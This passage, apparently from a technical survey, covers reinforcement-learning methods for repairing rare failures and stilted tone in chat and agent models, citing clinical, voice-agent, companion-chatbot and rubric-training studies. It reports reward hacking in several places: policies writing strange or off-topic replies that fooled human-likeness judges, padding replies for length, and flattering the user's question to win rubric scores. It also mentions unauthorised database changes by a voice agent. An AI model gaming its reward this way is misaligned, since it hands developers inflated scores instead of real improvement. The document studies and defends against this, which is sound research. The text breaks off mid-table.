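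GRPO improved when the larger gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it then matched distillation on medical questions and scored higher on science, 39.2 to 35.9. Distillation can't improve in the same way, because the student learns only from its own teacher. Distillation also recovered only about 20% of the improvement from putting the rubric in the prompt on medical questions, and 11% on science.

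For rare failures, distillation's token-by-token signal may matter more than the saving on judges. GRPO can't reward a warning about insulin that never appears in a rollout. In distillation, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next word at each point in the student's reply, including the first word of a warning that the student would never have written. Distillation could therefore close some availability gaps, if the model responds properly when the rubric is in its prompt. This is still a conjecture, because Rezaei and colleagues measured average scores, not rare failures. A developer can check how the model responds to the rubric by adding it to the prompt and sampling a few replies to the insulin message.

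## Whether reinforcement learning repairs rare failures

Most RL experiments report only average scores, so they can't show whether RL fixes rare failures. Murphy and Saenz tested this directly by using RL to try to repair the medical model they had fine-tuned on SFT data with too few emergencies.

The model, MedGemma 4B, assesses simulated patients with chest or abdominal pain. At each turn it either asks about one finding, such as low blood pressure, or ends the case by choosing an action, from routine care to emergency treatment. The researchers assigned a value to each action for each level of hidden risk. A rollout's score is the value of its final action minus 0.03 for each question asked. Since the researchers wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best strategy, and they counted a rollout as ideal if its score came within 0.03 of the best strategy's score.

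The researchers kept only 30% of the high-risk examples in the SFT data, and the resulting model did well on average over 200 test patients but badly on the 14 high-risk ones. When they sampled twelve rollouts per patient, though, all 14 high-risk patients had at least one ideal rollout. The model could produce ideal rollouts for these patients but not reliably, which RL should in principle be able to fix.

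They tried two variants of GRPO. Credit-assignment GRPO adds a bonus for each question in proportion to how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition. Decoupled GRPO trains questioning and deciding in separate phases, so the model first gathers findings and then acts on them.

| | After SFT | Credit-assignment GRPO | Decoupled GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, all patients | +0.337 | +0.236 | +0.292 |
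| Score, high-risk patients | −0.285 | +0.092 | +0.040 |
| Share of high-risk patients with an ideal rollout | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Share of low-risk patients with an ideal rollout | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Questions per patient | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

Both methods improved the typical high-risk rollout, but ideal rollouts became much rarer. Only 2 of the 14 high-risk patients still had an ideal rollout after credit-assignment GRPO, and only 5 did after decoupled GRPO. The other 186 patients fared worse on both measures. Judging from the averages, they lost about 0.14 each under credit-assignment GRPO and 0.07 under decoupled GRPO.

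### How the score can rise while ideal behaviour disappears

The average score depends on all twelve rollouts, while the share of cases with an ideal rollout depends only on the best one. In one emergency case, the ideal strategy was to ask four questions and choose emergency treatment, which scored 0.83. A model trained with plain GRPO most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which scored 0.17.

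Suppose a policy produces an ideal rollout, scoring 0.83, a fifth of the time and scores −0.56 (an invented figure) otherwise. Its average is −0.28, and it has a 93% chance of producing at least one ideal rollout in twelve attempts. A policy that always asks one question and then admits the patient averages 0.17. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the average by 0.45, but the patient never gets the right treatment.

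It is less obvious why RL would stop there, since the ideal rollout has the highest score in its group. Murphy and Saenz suggest that RL reinforced strategies that were easier to reach. The best strategy asks about four questions on average, so stopping early doesn't maximise even the average score. But a question makes up for its 0.03 penalty only if the agent then acts correctly on the answer. An agent that often fails to do so can raise its score immediately by asking fewer questions, whereas the ideal strategy needs several steps to go right in the same rollout.

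High-risk patients were also scarce in training. The settings imply about 240 groups of eight rollouts per run. If 7% of training patients were high-risk, as in the test set, only about 17 of those groups would have involved one.

The experiment is good evidence that RL can fail to repair a reliability gap, but weak evidence about how often this happens. The patients were synthetic, and the simulator answered every question truthfully with "present" or "absent". The high-risk results rest on 14 patients and a single training run per method. No run used plain GRPO for comparison. The overall score also fell, which suggests the bonuses or other settings were a poor fit for this model.

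### When RL undoes careful behaviour

In a second task, the agent decided whether to renew a prescription. SFT had taught it to ask careful questions, and RL made it less careful. Plain GRPO raised the average score from +0.318 to +0.431, while questions per patient fell from 2.8 to 1.3. On the seven high-risk patients, the score fell from +0.195 to +0.032, below the model's score of +0.151 before any SFT.

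Murphy and Saenz attribute the higher average to the agent asking fewer questions, but asking 1.5 fewer accounts for only 0.045 of the 0.113 gain. The agent must also have chosen better actions for ordinary patients. This makes the result more awkward for a developer, because the new version really was better for most people.

Every high-risk patient still had an ideal rollout among the twelve, even though the typical rollout had become much worse. In the repair test, the average improved while ideal rollouts vanished, so a developer needs to measure both. Checking them during training also helps. Credit-assignment GRPO kept the high-risk score at +0.205 at an early checkpoint, but the score had fallen to +0.043 by the end. These results also came from single runs.

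*Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which used RL to teach models to carry out tasks with software tools, reported a similar trade-off. On a multi-turn benchmark, one model, Granite-4.1-8B, improved by 6.5 points on tasks where a necessary tool was missing, but lost 1.5 points on basic tasks and 2.5 on tasks with long contexts. Its overall score rose by only 0.1 points.

### The favourable case: voice agents

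Fan and colleagues got much better results with voice agents. In their training environment, SpeechGym, one copy of a speech model plays a customer and another plays the agent, which has to look up and change records in a database. They trained the agent with GRPO and tested it on τ-Voice, a separate benchmark with different voices, telephone-quality sound and another simulated customer:

| | Before RL | After RL |
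|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 24% | 53% |
| Tasks with a dead loop | 14% | 5% |
| Tasks with an unauthorised change to a record | 23% | 10% |
| Recovery after mishearing the caller | 42% | 62% |

The trained agent asked callers to spell their names, and when one way of looking up a record failed, it tried another. The reward did not specify either tactic. The agent also used slightly fewer turns than before, so longer calls do not explain its success.

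Fan and colleagues started from the released Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and describe no SFT on these tasks. The experiment therefore shows that RL can improve a general model at a new job, but SFT on good example calls might have produced some of the same gain. τ-Voice uses the same underlying tasks as the training environment, so the results show that the agent could handle new voices and callers, but not whether it could handle new kinds of request.

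### Why the results differ

The voice agent's failures were common in training. Dead loops occurred in 29% of calls, and at that rate about three quarters of groups of four rollouts contain at least one. GRPO therefore had many failures to penalize and many calls without loops to compare them with.

The reward also penalised the failure directly. Each failed database call subtracted 0.1, each successful one added 0.1, and completing the task added 1. An agent that repeated a failing call ten times lost about as much reward as it could gain by completing the task. With only the final reward, all the scores within a group were identical in 84% of groups, so those groups produced no update. With the per-call rewards, that share fell to 0.4%. The main experiments don't compare the two rewards on final success, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the per-call rewards.

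In the clinic, the reward penalised missed emergencies, but it also penalised the questions needed to find them, and it did so for every patient. The conflict was smaller for the voice agent. When the agent has misheard a caller's name, having the caller spell it helps the caller and makes the agent's next lookup work.

Neither experiment tested a failure as rare as one conversation in a thousand. A failure that occurs in one rollout in 10,000 has only a 17% chance of appearing at all in a run of 1,920 rollouts, about the size of the clinical runs. The success with voice agents is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can fix failures that occur often in training. These failures may still be rare in ordinary use if the developer deliberately makes them common in training.

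### What RL teaches about recovery

The improvement in recovery fits a wider pattern. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL on multi-step tasks, including programming and a game of crossing a frozen lake. The researchers put both versions in identical situations and scored each one's next step. The RL version did better in only 47% of programming situations and 43% of game situations.

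They then inserted a mistake just before the step. Now the RL version did better in 67% and 66% of situations. It also finished the task more often, at 38.5% versus 22.9% in programming and 51.3% versus 38.6% in the game.

RL did little to lower the error rate $\varepsilon$ in the classic bound $T^2\varepsilon$, but it made a mistake less likely to ruin the remaining steps. That helps an agent stuck in a loop, but it is much less use to the customer who has run out of insulin, who may leave after one reply. Zhu and colleagues found that RL's advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when they allowed only a few turns. To address this, they propose varying the number of turns allowed during training.

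### Adding the missing cases

The most direct remedy is to add the missing situation to the SFT data, and the prescription task shows that this can work. Before SFT, the model produced no ideal rollout in twelve attempts for any of the seven high-risk patients. After SFT on well-chosen conversations, it produced at least one for each of them, although the average score for these patients rose only from +0.151 to +0.195. For biased SFT data, Murphy and Saenz suggest adding targeted examples or sampling high-risk cases more often, but they did not test either as a repair.

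Ordinary successful conversations may not be the best examples for SFT, because an agent can make a mistake, correct it by luck and still complete the task, and SFT would teach the mistake too. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains agents to analyse disasters from geographic data, instead finds frequent errors in the model's own rollouts, replaces each wrong action with a verified correct one at the same point, and runs SFT on the corrections before RL. This method is close to DAgger.

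Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge for a good reply, and a few example conversations may not supply it. For reasoning tasks, *Where RL Breaks* (2026) proposes finding phrases that tend to appear in failed rollouts, searching the pretraining data for text that contains them, training the model further on that text, and then repeating RL. It argues that during RL, the model learns how to continue from a difficult point only from the few successful continuations it happens to sample there.

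### Choosing prompts and weighting groups

A developer can also change how often difficult prompts appear in RL. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) compared ways of choosing a limited number of prompts for GRPO on reasoning tasks. Training on the hardest 10%, where the original model failed most often, produced gains of up to 47%. Easy prompts produced gains of 3% to 15%, because the model soon answered them correctly every time, leaving no differences in reward for GRPO to train on.

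Difficulty is different from rarity, though. A refund question that the agent gets wrong once in a thousand attempts would count as one of the easiest prompts, so this method would leave it out. At the other extreme, a prompt on which every rollout fails produces no update, however often it appears. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes this problem in a model that has to decide whether to intervene. Performance still levelled off after its developers substantially increased the usable training signal.

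Choosing the hardest prompts works best for failures in rare situations that the agent sometimes handles well. The clinical repair test was such a case, but nobody has reported rerunning it with more high-risk patients.

Weighting by group makes the priority explicit. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides prompts into $B$ groups by difficulty and uses the objective

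$$\min_\theta\; \max_{q}\; \sum_{b=1}^{B} q_b\, L_b(\theta)$$

where $L_b(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $b$, and the weights $q_b$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The inner maximum puts all the weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. If the shop made emergencies a group of their own, they would dominate training until the agent handled them about as well as its next-worst group. In the ordinary average they would have a weight of 1 in 20,000.

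The choice of groups matters because grouping by difficulty could mix a few emergencies with thousands of hard but harmless questions, so the emergencies would again count for little. A group that the model cannot yet solve at all is also a problem, since it would take up weight without producing any good rollouts.

### Training on the worst replies

When a common question occasionally gets a terrible answer, the developer needs more samples of the answer. Ordinary RL produces fewer and fewer of them as it succeeds. Consider a policy with only two possible replies to a prompt, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0 and probability $p$. If the difference between their logits is $z$, then $p = 1/(1+e^z)$, and the expected reward $1-p$ rises with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. Following that gradient at speed $\eta$ gives

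$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2 \approx -\eta\,p^2$$

for small $p$. The solution is $1/p \approx 1/p_0 + \eta t$, where $p_0$ is the starting probability. Reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes 900 units of $\eta t$, and reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% takes 9,000. Each further factor of ten takes ten times as much training.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model to write bad replies. Its target distribution is

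$$\sigma(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-c\,r(x,y)}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This has the same form as the optimum of KL-regularised RL, with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose a bad reply has probability one in 10,000 and reward −5, and all other replies have reward 5. With $c=1$, the bad reply's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and it makes up 69% of the target distribution. The main model then trains with ordinary RL on its own replies and, in addition, lowers the probability of the bad ones.

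In a toy experiment with two-token outputs, ordinary RL quickly reduced the probability of offensive words but then made little further progress. The new method reduced it much further with almost no difference in average reward. With chat models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, it also achieved a better balance between average reward and the frequency of very bad replies. It used the same number of samples as ordinary RL, but half as many updates to the main model. When Zhao and colleagues used a weaker KL penalty, which made training take longer to settle, ordinary RL did better with its extra updates. They also warn that someone could misuse the second model, since its purpose is to write harmful replies.

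A simpler alternative is to change the objective. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, report results for policies trained at different values of $\alpha$. Higher scores are better in this table:

| Task | Scored on | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
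|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 20% of replies | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| | Worst 80% of replies | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Writing positive film reviews | Worst 20% of replies | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| | Worst 80% of replies | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Focusing on the tail improved the worst replies in both tasks. It worsened results on the broader measure for film reviews but not for harmful answers. The decline for film reviews is uncertain because their scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. The model also had only 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model with an adjustable $\alpha$, which nearly matched separate models trained for each level. With such a model, a company could make the agent more cautious for medical questions than for small talk.

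Both methods work on the worst replies to a given prompt, then average over prompts. They suit an agent that invents a refund policy once in a thousand replies to the same prompt. Messages about insulin would still count only in proportion to their share of the training prompts, so a developer would also need to add more of them or give them more weight.

### Rewarding intermediate steps

Credit for individual steps can distinguish a rollout that nearly succeeded from one that went wrong immediately. The best-replicated result in the clinical study supports this approach. Using three runs per method, each starting from the untrained model, Murphy and Saenz found that credit for informative questions raised the overall score from +0.285 under plain GRPO to +0.313, and the share of moderate-risk patients with an ideal rollout from 38% to 67%. There were 35 moderate-risk patients but only two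 high-risk ones, so this comparison provides little evidence about the rarest cases.

The bonus has to be the right size. In a third task, on choosing a dose, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 on the study's scale, so a bonus of $\lambda$ per unit of uncertainty removed offsets the 0.03 penalty for asking when $\lambda$ is at least 0.09. The ideal strategy asked about 2.8 questions per patient. The agent asked 1.2 with $\lambda = 0.03$, 2.7 with 0.1, and 4.1 with 0.2. Even with $\lambda = 0.1$, the average score was slightly below the untrained model's.

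Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, tested step rewards in customer service. They started from an SFT model with 30 billion parameters and trained it on airline requests. The test used 50 different requests, with four attempts at each:

| Training | Attempts that succeeded | Requests handled correctly all four times |
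|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 58.0% | not stated |
| Plain GRPO | 54.0% | 30% |
| Turn-by-turn GRPO, reward for the outcome only | 68.0% | 44% |
| Turn-by-turn GRPO, step rewards set by intuition | 54.0% | 28% |
| Calibrated step rewards | 69.5% | 53% |

The intuitive rewards included 0.3 for looking up a record. In a failed conversation, the penalty for the outcome outweighed this reward, so training discouraged lookups that the agent needed. Modecrua and colleagues checked which steps correlated with success in 5,952 rollouts. Lookups were equally common in successes and failures, so they set that reward to zero. Database changes that were not in the reference solution occurred almost entirely in failures, so they replaced the small reward for those changes with a penalty.

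The runs also differed in length and learning rate, so the table does not isolate the effect of the rewards. The researchers attribute 70% of the gap between the outcome-only and intuitive versions to the learning rate. The calibrated version succeeded in three more attempts out of 200 than the outcome-only version. Its lead is larger in requests handled correctly all four times, which is the better measure of reliability because a request fails if any of its four attempts does.

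The voice agent also earned a reward for successful lookups, apparently without this problem. One possible reason is that voice lookups often fail because the agent misheard a name or number, so a successful one is better evidence of progress than a successful text lookup.

Step rewards require a way to judge each step. Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move in their lake-crossing game, and rewards based on those values helped when turns were limited. On a tool-use benchmark with no exact values, the methods with more detailed signals did about as well as plain GRPO.

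### Rewriting failed dialogues

A failed conversation often contains a recognisable moment when a different reply would have helped. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, used such moments to create new training data. They started with 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to a children's charity.

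A language model read each finished conversation, including the other person's reactions, and suggested a better line at some point in it. A second model continued the conversation from the new line, and a language model estimated the resulting donation. The added conversations brought the data to five times its original size. The researchers then trained the agent with offline RL, which learns from stored conversations.

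Off-the-shelf models were too agreeable to play the potential donors, so the researchers fine-tuned the second model on the human conversations. They also trained a "hard" version on the least successful quarter of those conversations, to represent people who resist persuasion.

With simulated donors, half of them unfriendly or sceptical, the RL agent raised an average of $0.85. An agent trained with SFT on the best original conversations raised $0.42, and one trained with SFT on the best of the expanded set raised $0.51. The rewritten data alone therefore helped only a little, and most of the gain came with RL. Hong and colleagues' explanation is that the SFT agents were trained only on successes, so they had learned little about how to respond when someone refused. In a test with 15 real people, the RL agent raised $0.57 and the SFT agent $0.31, but donations varied too widely for such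 a small test to be conclusive.

Refusals are common in fundraising, so this was not a test of rare failures. The method could still help with them, because one bad conversation can yield many corrected versions. A developer could take one insulin message that the shop's agent mishandled and generate conversations in which the agent asks about the missed dose and the customer answers in different ways. But someone would first have to find that message, and the model playing the customer would have to respond as a frightened person might.

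## Rewards for natural tone

Robotic phrasing is in one respect an easier target for RL than a missed emergency. The stock apology appears in most rollouts, and the SFT model can usually produce something better, so training has many responses to penalise and some to reward. Scoring is harder, because a developer can check a refund period against the shop's policy but has no such document for tone. Developers have tried scoring tone with formulas, classifiers that distinguish human from machine writing, and rubrics.

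### Formulas against dull replies

Neural chat models of the mid-2010s, which learned only by imitation, tended to give dull replies such as "I don't know" to almost anything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) attacked this with a weighted sum of three hand-written rewards. The best known is for ease of answering. It takes a list $S$ of dull replies and measures how improbable they are as answers to the turn $a$ that the model has just written:

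$$r_{\text{ease}}(a) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{|s|}\log p(s\mid a)$$

Here $|s|$ is the length of the dull reply, and adjusting for it makes long and short replies count equally. A turn scores well if "I don't know" is an unlikely response to it. Another reward penalises an agent for repeating the meaning of its previous turn. The last reward keeps the conversation coherent. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes it as combining the probability of the turn given the earlier conversation with the probability of the earlier conversation given the turn, again adjusted for length. Without it, ungrammatical or irrelevant turns could score well on the other two.

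These formulas suit small talk better than customer service. When the shop's agent writes "It should be with you by noon", the most likely answer is "Thanks", which is dull but also suggests that the reply worked. None of the three rewards would penalize stiff phrasing such as "Kindly be advised that your consignment has incurred a delay".

### A classifier for human writing

A developer can learn the reward formula from examples instead of writing it by hand. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish lines written by people from lines written by models, then rewards the policy whenever the classifier labels its reply as human-written. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried several versions of this method in *Echo-N1* while building a companion chatbot for the start-up NatureSelect, and they describe their failures in detail.

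In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a mixture that included conversations between pairs of annotators who chatted over four or five days. Editors had removed typing errors and verbal tics from these conversations. During RL, the reward for human-likeness was 1 if a judge gave "human" a higher probability than "machine", and 0 otherwise.

The first judges were frontier models with a prompt explaining what to look for. The reward kept rising during training while the replies became stranger. One reply was a breathless speech that rejected "secular morality" and ended by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with 95% confidence, on the grounds that a person overcome by emotion loses control of sentences in this way.

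Zhang and colleagues kept such outputs as a test set of "hard negatives" and trained judges of their own, which were language models that reason before giving a label. One version saw only the reply. The other also saw the conversation, and its training data included human conversations in which a machine-written reply had replaced the last human one. It also included pairs of conversations with their final user messages swapped, so that wording alone would not give the answer away. This table shows how often each judge was right:

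| Judge | Ordinary test set | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained, sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained, sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

A prompted judge had already got the hard negatives wrong, so the prompted models' low scores on them are partly to be expected. Their scores on the ordinary test set are stronger evidence against these models, because random guessing would score 50%.

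Zhang and colleagues found only the judge with the 31% score usable in RL. The judge that sees only the reply did about as well on ordinary text and almost three times as well on the hard negatives, but using it in RL led to severe reward hacking, with the policy writing natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation.

### Why the more accurate judge failed

Test accuracy describes a judge's performance on a fixed collection of text, whereas RL moves the policy towards whatever the judge accepts. Suppose 90% of the SFT model's replies are relevant but stilted, 6% are relevant and natural, and 4% are natural but beside the point. A judge that sees only the reply gives 1 to both of the natural kinds. With $\beta = 0.25$, the optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective multiplies their weights by about 55, and the shares become:

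| Replies | Before RL | Judge sees only the reply | Judge sees the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, stilted | 90% | 14% | 21% |
| Relevant, natural | 6% | 52% | 78% |
| Irrelevant, natural | 4% | 34% | 1% |

The judge in the middle column makes no mistakes at its own task, which is to recognize lines that sound human. "Sorry, it's running late" sounds human even when the customer has asked how to return a coat. A test made of single lines could not have exposed this problem because it leaves out the customer's question.

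The other judge's success is harder to explain, because it accepted about two thirds of the hard negatives. Those texts came from a policy that had been exploiting a different judge's mistakes, and a policy trained against the new judge may never have learned to write that way. A second reward, for empathy, may also have given such speeches low scores. Zhang and colleagues don't settle the question, and they describe the reply-only judge's failure without giving figures.

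The empathy reward produced a similar surprise. They compared WorldPM-72B, a conventional reward model, with a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons about the user before comparing two replies. WorldPM was more accurate on held-out preference pairs (98.0% to 93.3%) and on replies from an unfamiliar model (78.3% to 69.0%). In RL, however, WorldPM drove replies to the maximum permitted length within a few steps. The preferred replies in its training data were usually longer, so length helped it predict preferences on the test but was harmful to maximise in RL. With the reasoning judge, the reward rose steadily and reply length did not spike.

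A judge needs to be accurate on the replies that the policy learns to write from its scores, and those replies don't exist until training begins. A short trial run with each candidate judge, in which someone reads the highest-scoring rollouts, is therefore probably a better basis for choosing than a held-out test set. The test set can still rule out a judge that fails on ordinary text.

### References and binary scores

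Zhang and colleagues also tried to make WorldPM harder to exploit. They changed the reward from its raw score to its Bradley–Terry probability that a rollout was better than a fixed reference reply to the same message. This delayed the start of reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Rounding the probability to 0 or 1 delayed it as well, but neither change prevented it.

They explain the binary result by saying that people naturally judge which of two replies is better and seldom think in calibrated probabilities, so a yes-or-no reward is closer to the real preference. Binary rewards may also do less to encourage padding. Suppose that padding a reply raises its score from 2 points above the reference to 4 points above. The raw reward rises by 2, the probability rises only from 0.88 to 0.98, and the binary reward doesn't rise at all. GRPO's rescaling can still turn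 that difference of 0.1 into a strong training signal, but when every reply in a group beats the reference, the binary rewards are all equal and give no signal.

That protection also stops the policy from learning from genuine improvements once it beats the reference every time. Zhang and colleagues took their references for the main training run from Gemini 2.5 Pro replies rated 3 out of 5, and removed prompts on which the policy already won consistently.

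### What Echo-N1 gained and lost

The final model, trained on the sum of the two rewards, beat the original Qwen3-32B in 79.9% of comparisons on emotional conversations and beat the SFT version in 65.9%. These results are oddly inconsistent, because the SFT version had lost to the original in 64.8% of comparisons. If all three models lay on one scale of quality, the final model should have beaten the SFT version about 88% of the time. The comparisons may be noisy, or the judge may have valued different things in different pairings.

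| Test | Original | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning test | 45.5 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 79.0 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| CharacterEval, human-likeness | 2.85 | 3.08 | 3.12 |

The private test measures whether a companion keeps track of who said what, remembers the previous 15 turns, understands time and uses common sense. Its scores are consistent with a 55-question test on which the model answered 25 questions correctly before SFT, 16 after SFT and 19 after RL. If so, RL with a tone reward recovered only three of the nine correct answers lost in SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the SFT data, in which role-play was plentiful but companionship made up only 4.45%.

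SFT also accounts for most of the gain in human-likeness on CharacterEval. The evidence for RL comes more from 30 simulated conversations with people in distress. The original model succeeded in none of them and scored 13.7 out of 30 for natural language, while Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 and scored 21.7. However, a panel of prompted frontier models gave the naturalness scores, and in the same study such models had done no better than chance at recognising human writing. One panel member, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the reference replies for the empathy reward.

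### Retraining the classifier

A classifier that was accurate at the start of RL can be wrong by the end because the policy has changed. Given equal numbers of human and machine texts, the ideal classifier assigns a text $y$ the probability

$$D(y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y) + p_{\text{policy}}(y)}$$

Suppose "hiya" begins 2% of people's messages and 0.1% of the model's. The word is then strong evidence that a human wrote the message, with $D = 0.02/0.021 \approx 0.95$. RL makes the model use the word more often. Once it begins 40% of the model's messages, the correct value is $0.02/0.42 \approx 0.05$, but a fixed classifier still outputs 0.95.

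In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) therefore retrained their classifier every 25 steps of RL, a method borrowed from the adversarial training of image generators. They were training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to act as a simulated user, which developers use to test agents. The 395-million-parameter classifier read the user's side of each conversation and the user's goal. Half of the data for each retraining came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones.

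The total reward was

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator gets across, and termination rewards ending the conversation at the right time. Quality is 0 if the simulator copies out its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts talking like the assistant, which wipes out everything else. The next table compares ways of computing the naturalness reward. A conversation passes as human if it fools at least one of three detectors, and it is valid if it also meets the standards for coverage, termination and quality:

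| Training | Passes as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| RL without a naturalness reward | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| RL, fixed classifier | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| RL, LLM judge scoring from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| RL, LLM judge comparing with a real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| RL, retrained classifier | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards made the simulator less natural than it was with no such reward. In early experiments with a fixed classifier, the simulator maximised the reward within 75 steps by writing fewer, longer messages. The LLM judges failed too, which agrees with the Echo-N1 results on prompted models. Gul and colleagues argue that naturalness is a property of a whole body of text, and that a judge can't infer it from instructions or a few examples.

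The retrained classifier's lead over SFT is smaller than it looks, because passing requires fooling only one detector. Pangram, which is built to spot AI text of any kind, rated the simulator as more human after RL, at 59.2% compared with 50.7%. But the average score fell from 50.7% to 36.1% with a classifier trained on many simulators, and from 25.3% to 9.4% with one trained specifically on the model under test. RL had evidently given the simulator new habits that a specialised classifier could detect. It kept the simulator on task with a modest loss of naturalness, and Gul and colleagues regard closing the gap to real users as an open problem.

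A retrained classifier can also penalise phrases that the shop's agent repeats across conversations, which most rewards for single replies can't do, because it learns how often the policy currently uses a phrase and how often people do. It would need a supply of transcripts from good human agents. The experiments with simulated users don't measure whether verbal tics decline.

### Rubrics for tone

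The shop can specify a friendly but brief style more easily with a rubric than with a classifier, and it can change the style by rewriting the rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) wrote or generated more than 10,000 rubrics at Ant Group and used them to train Rubicon, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, on about 5,000 examples.

Their rubric for a "plain narrative" style asks a judge for three scores from 1 to 5:

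- **Voice and tone:** calm acceptance, concrete physical detail and restrained emotion.
- **Content and ideas:** insights that come out of lived experience without lecturing, and respect for ordinary life.
- **Language:** short, plain sentences, specific details and a natural rhythm.

The judge must treat any hint of artificiality as a significant failure, along with clichés and generic remarks about life.

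A plain weighted sum of these scores lets a policy make up for a bad score on one criterion with a very good one on another. Huang and colleagues add several devices to limit this. A veto sets the whole reward to zero when a reply fails an essential criterion. Saturation makes further improvement on a criterion count for less once its score is already high. In symbols, the two together could look like this:

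$$r(x,y) = v(x,y)\sum_{k} w_k\, f\big(s_k(x,y)\big)$$

where $v$ is 0 if a veto applies and 1 otherwise, $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $f$ is a function that flattens out. Suppose one reply to the late-parcel customer scores 5 for warmth and 1 for usefulness, while another scores 3 for both. A plain sum gives each of them 6. If $f$ is the square root, the lopsided reply gets 3.24 and the balanced one 3.46. Two further devices let one criterion's score affect the value of another and stretch the differences between replies that all score highly, so that training can still tell good from very good.

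Vetoes also served as a defence against reward hacking. In early runs the reward rose sharply without the replies getting better. Huang and colleagues read the suspiciously high-scoring rollouts and noticed two habits, opening with praise for the user's question and adding a note about how thorough or well organised the answer was. They wrote a separate rubric that gives zero to any reply that does either. "This is a great question" triggers it, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the subject rather than the question. With the veto in place, training stayed stable for longer. The veto could only catch habits that someone had already noticed, so finding new ones would mean reading more rollouts.

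Across seven benchmarks, Rubicon scored 5.2 points higher on average than the model it started from:

| Benchmark | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Judgemark | +13.0 |
| EQ-Bench3 | +6.2 |
| IFScale | +6.1 |
| Collie | +4.5 |
| WritingBench | +4.5 |
| Creative Writing | +4.1 |
| IFEval | −1.9 |

The largest gain by far is on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades other writing. Without it, the average gain is 3.9 points. IFScale, Collie and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions, so only some of the seven benchmarks are closely related to tone. Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings of the replies and found that scores on standard benchmarks did not consistently match these ratings. The evidence that Rubicon sounds less like a machine therefore consists largely of sample replies.

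The small loss on IFEval would have been larger without a change in the training schedule. Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points and the Collie score by 6.0. Training only on instruction-following lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2. The paper calls this the seesaw effect and reduces it by training on instructions first and on creative and emotional tasks afterwards. Rubicon's average on reasoning tests barely changed, but its score on a programming test fell by 4.3 points.

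### Criteria that change during a conversation

The right tone for a customer may change during a conversation. Someone whose parcel has vanished may want sympathy at first, but by the time they ask how to claim a refund, more sympathy gets in the way. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a new rubric at every turn. The model divides the weight among understanding the user's situation, responding to their feelings and helping them act, and writes specific criteria under each heading. All rollouts for a given turn are graded against the same rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

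They trained the rubric writer partly on 2,800 human choices between replies. After training, the weight on feelings was highest early in a conversation and declined until, around the eighth turn, understanding overtook it. To find out how much this flexibility mattered, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with weaker versions of the reward and tested it on SentientBench, a set of conversations with simulated users:

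| Reward | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Single number from a reward model | 22.9 |
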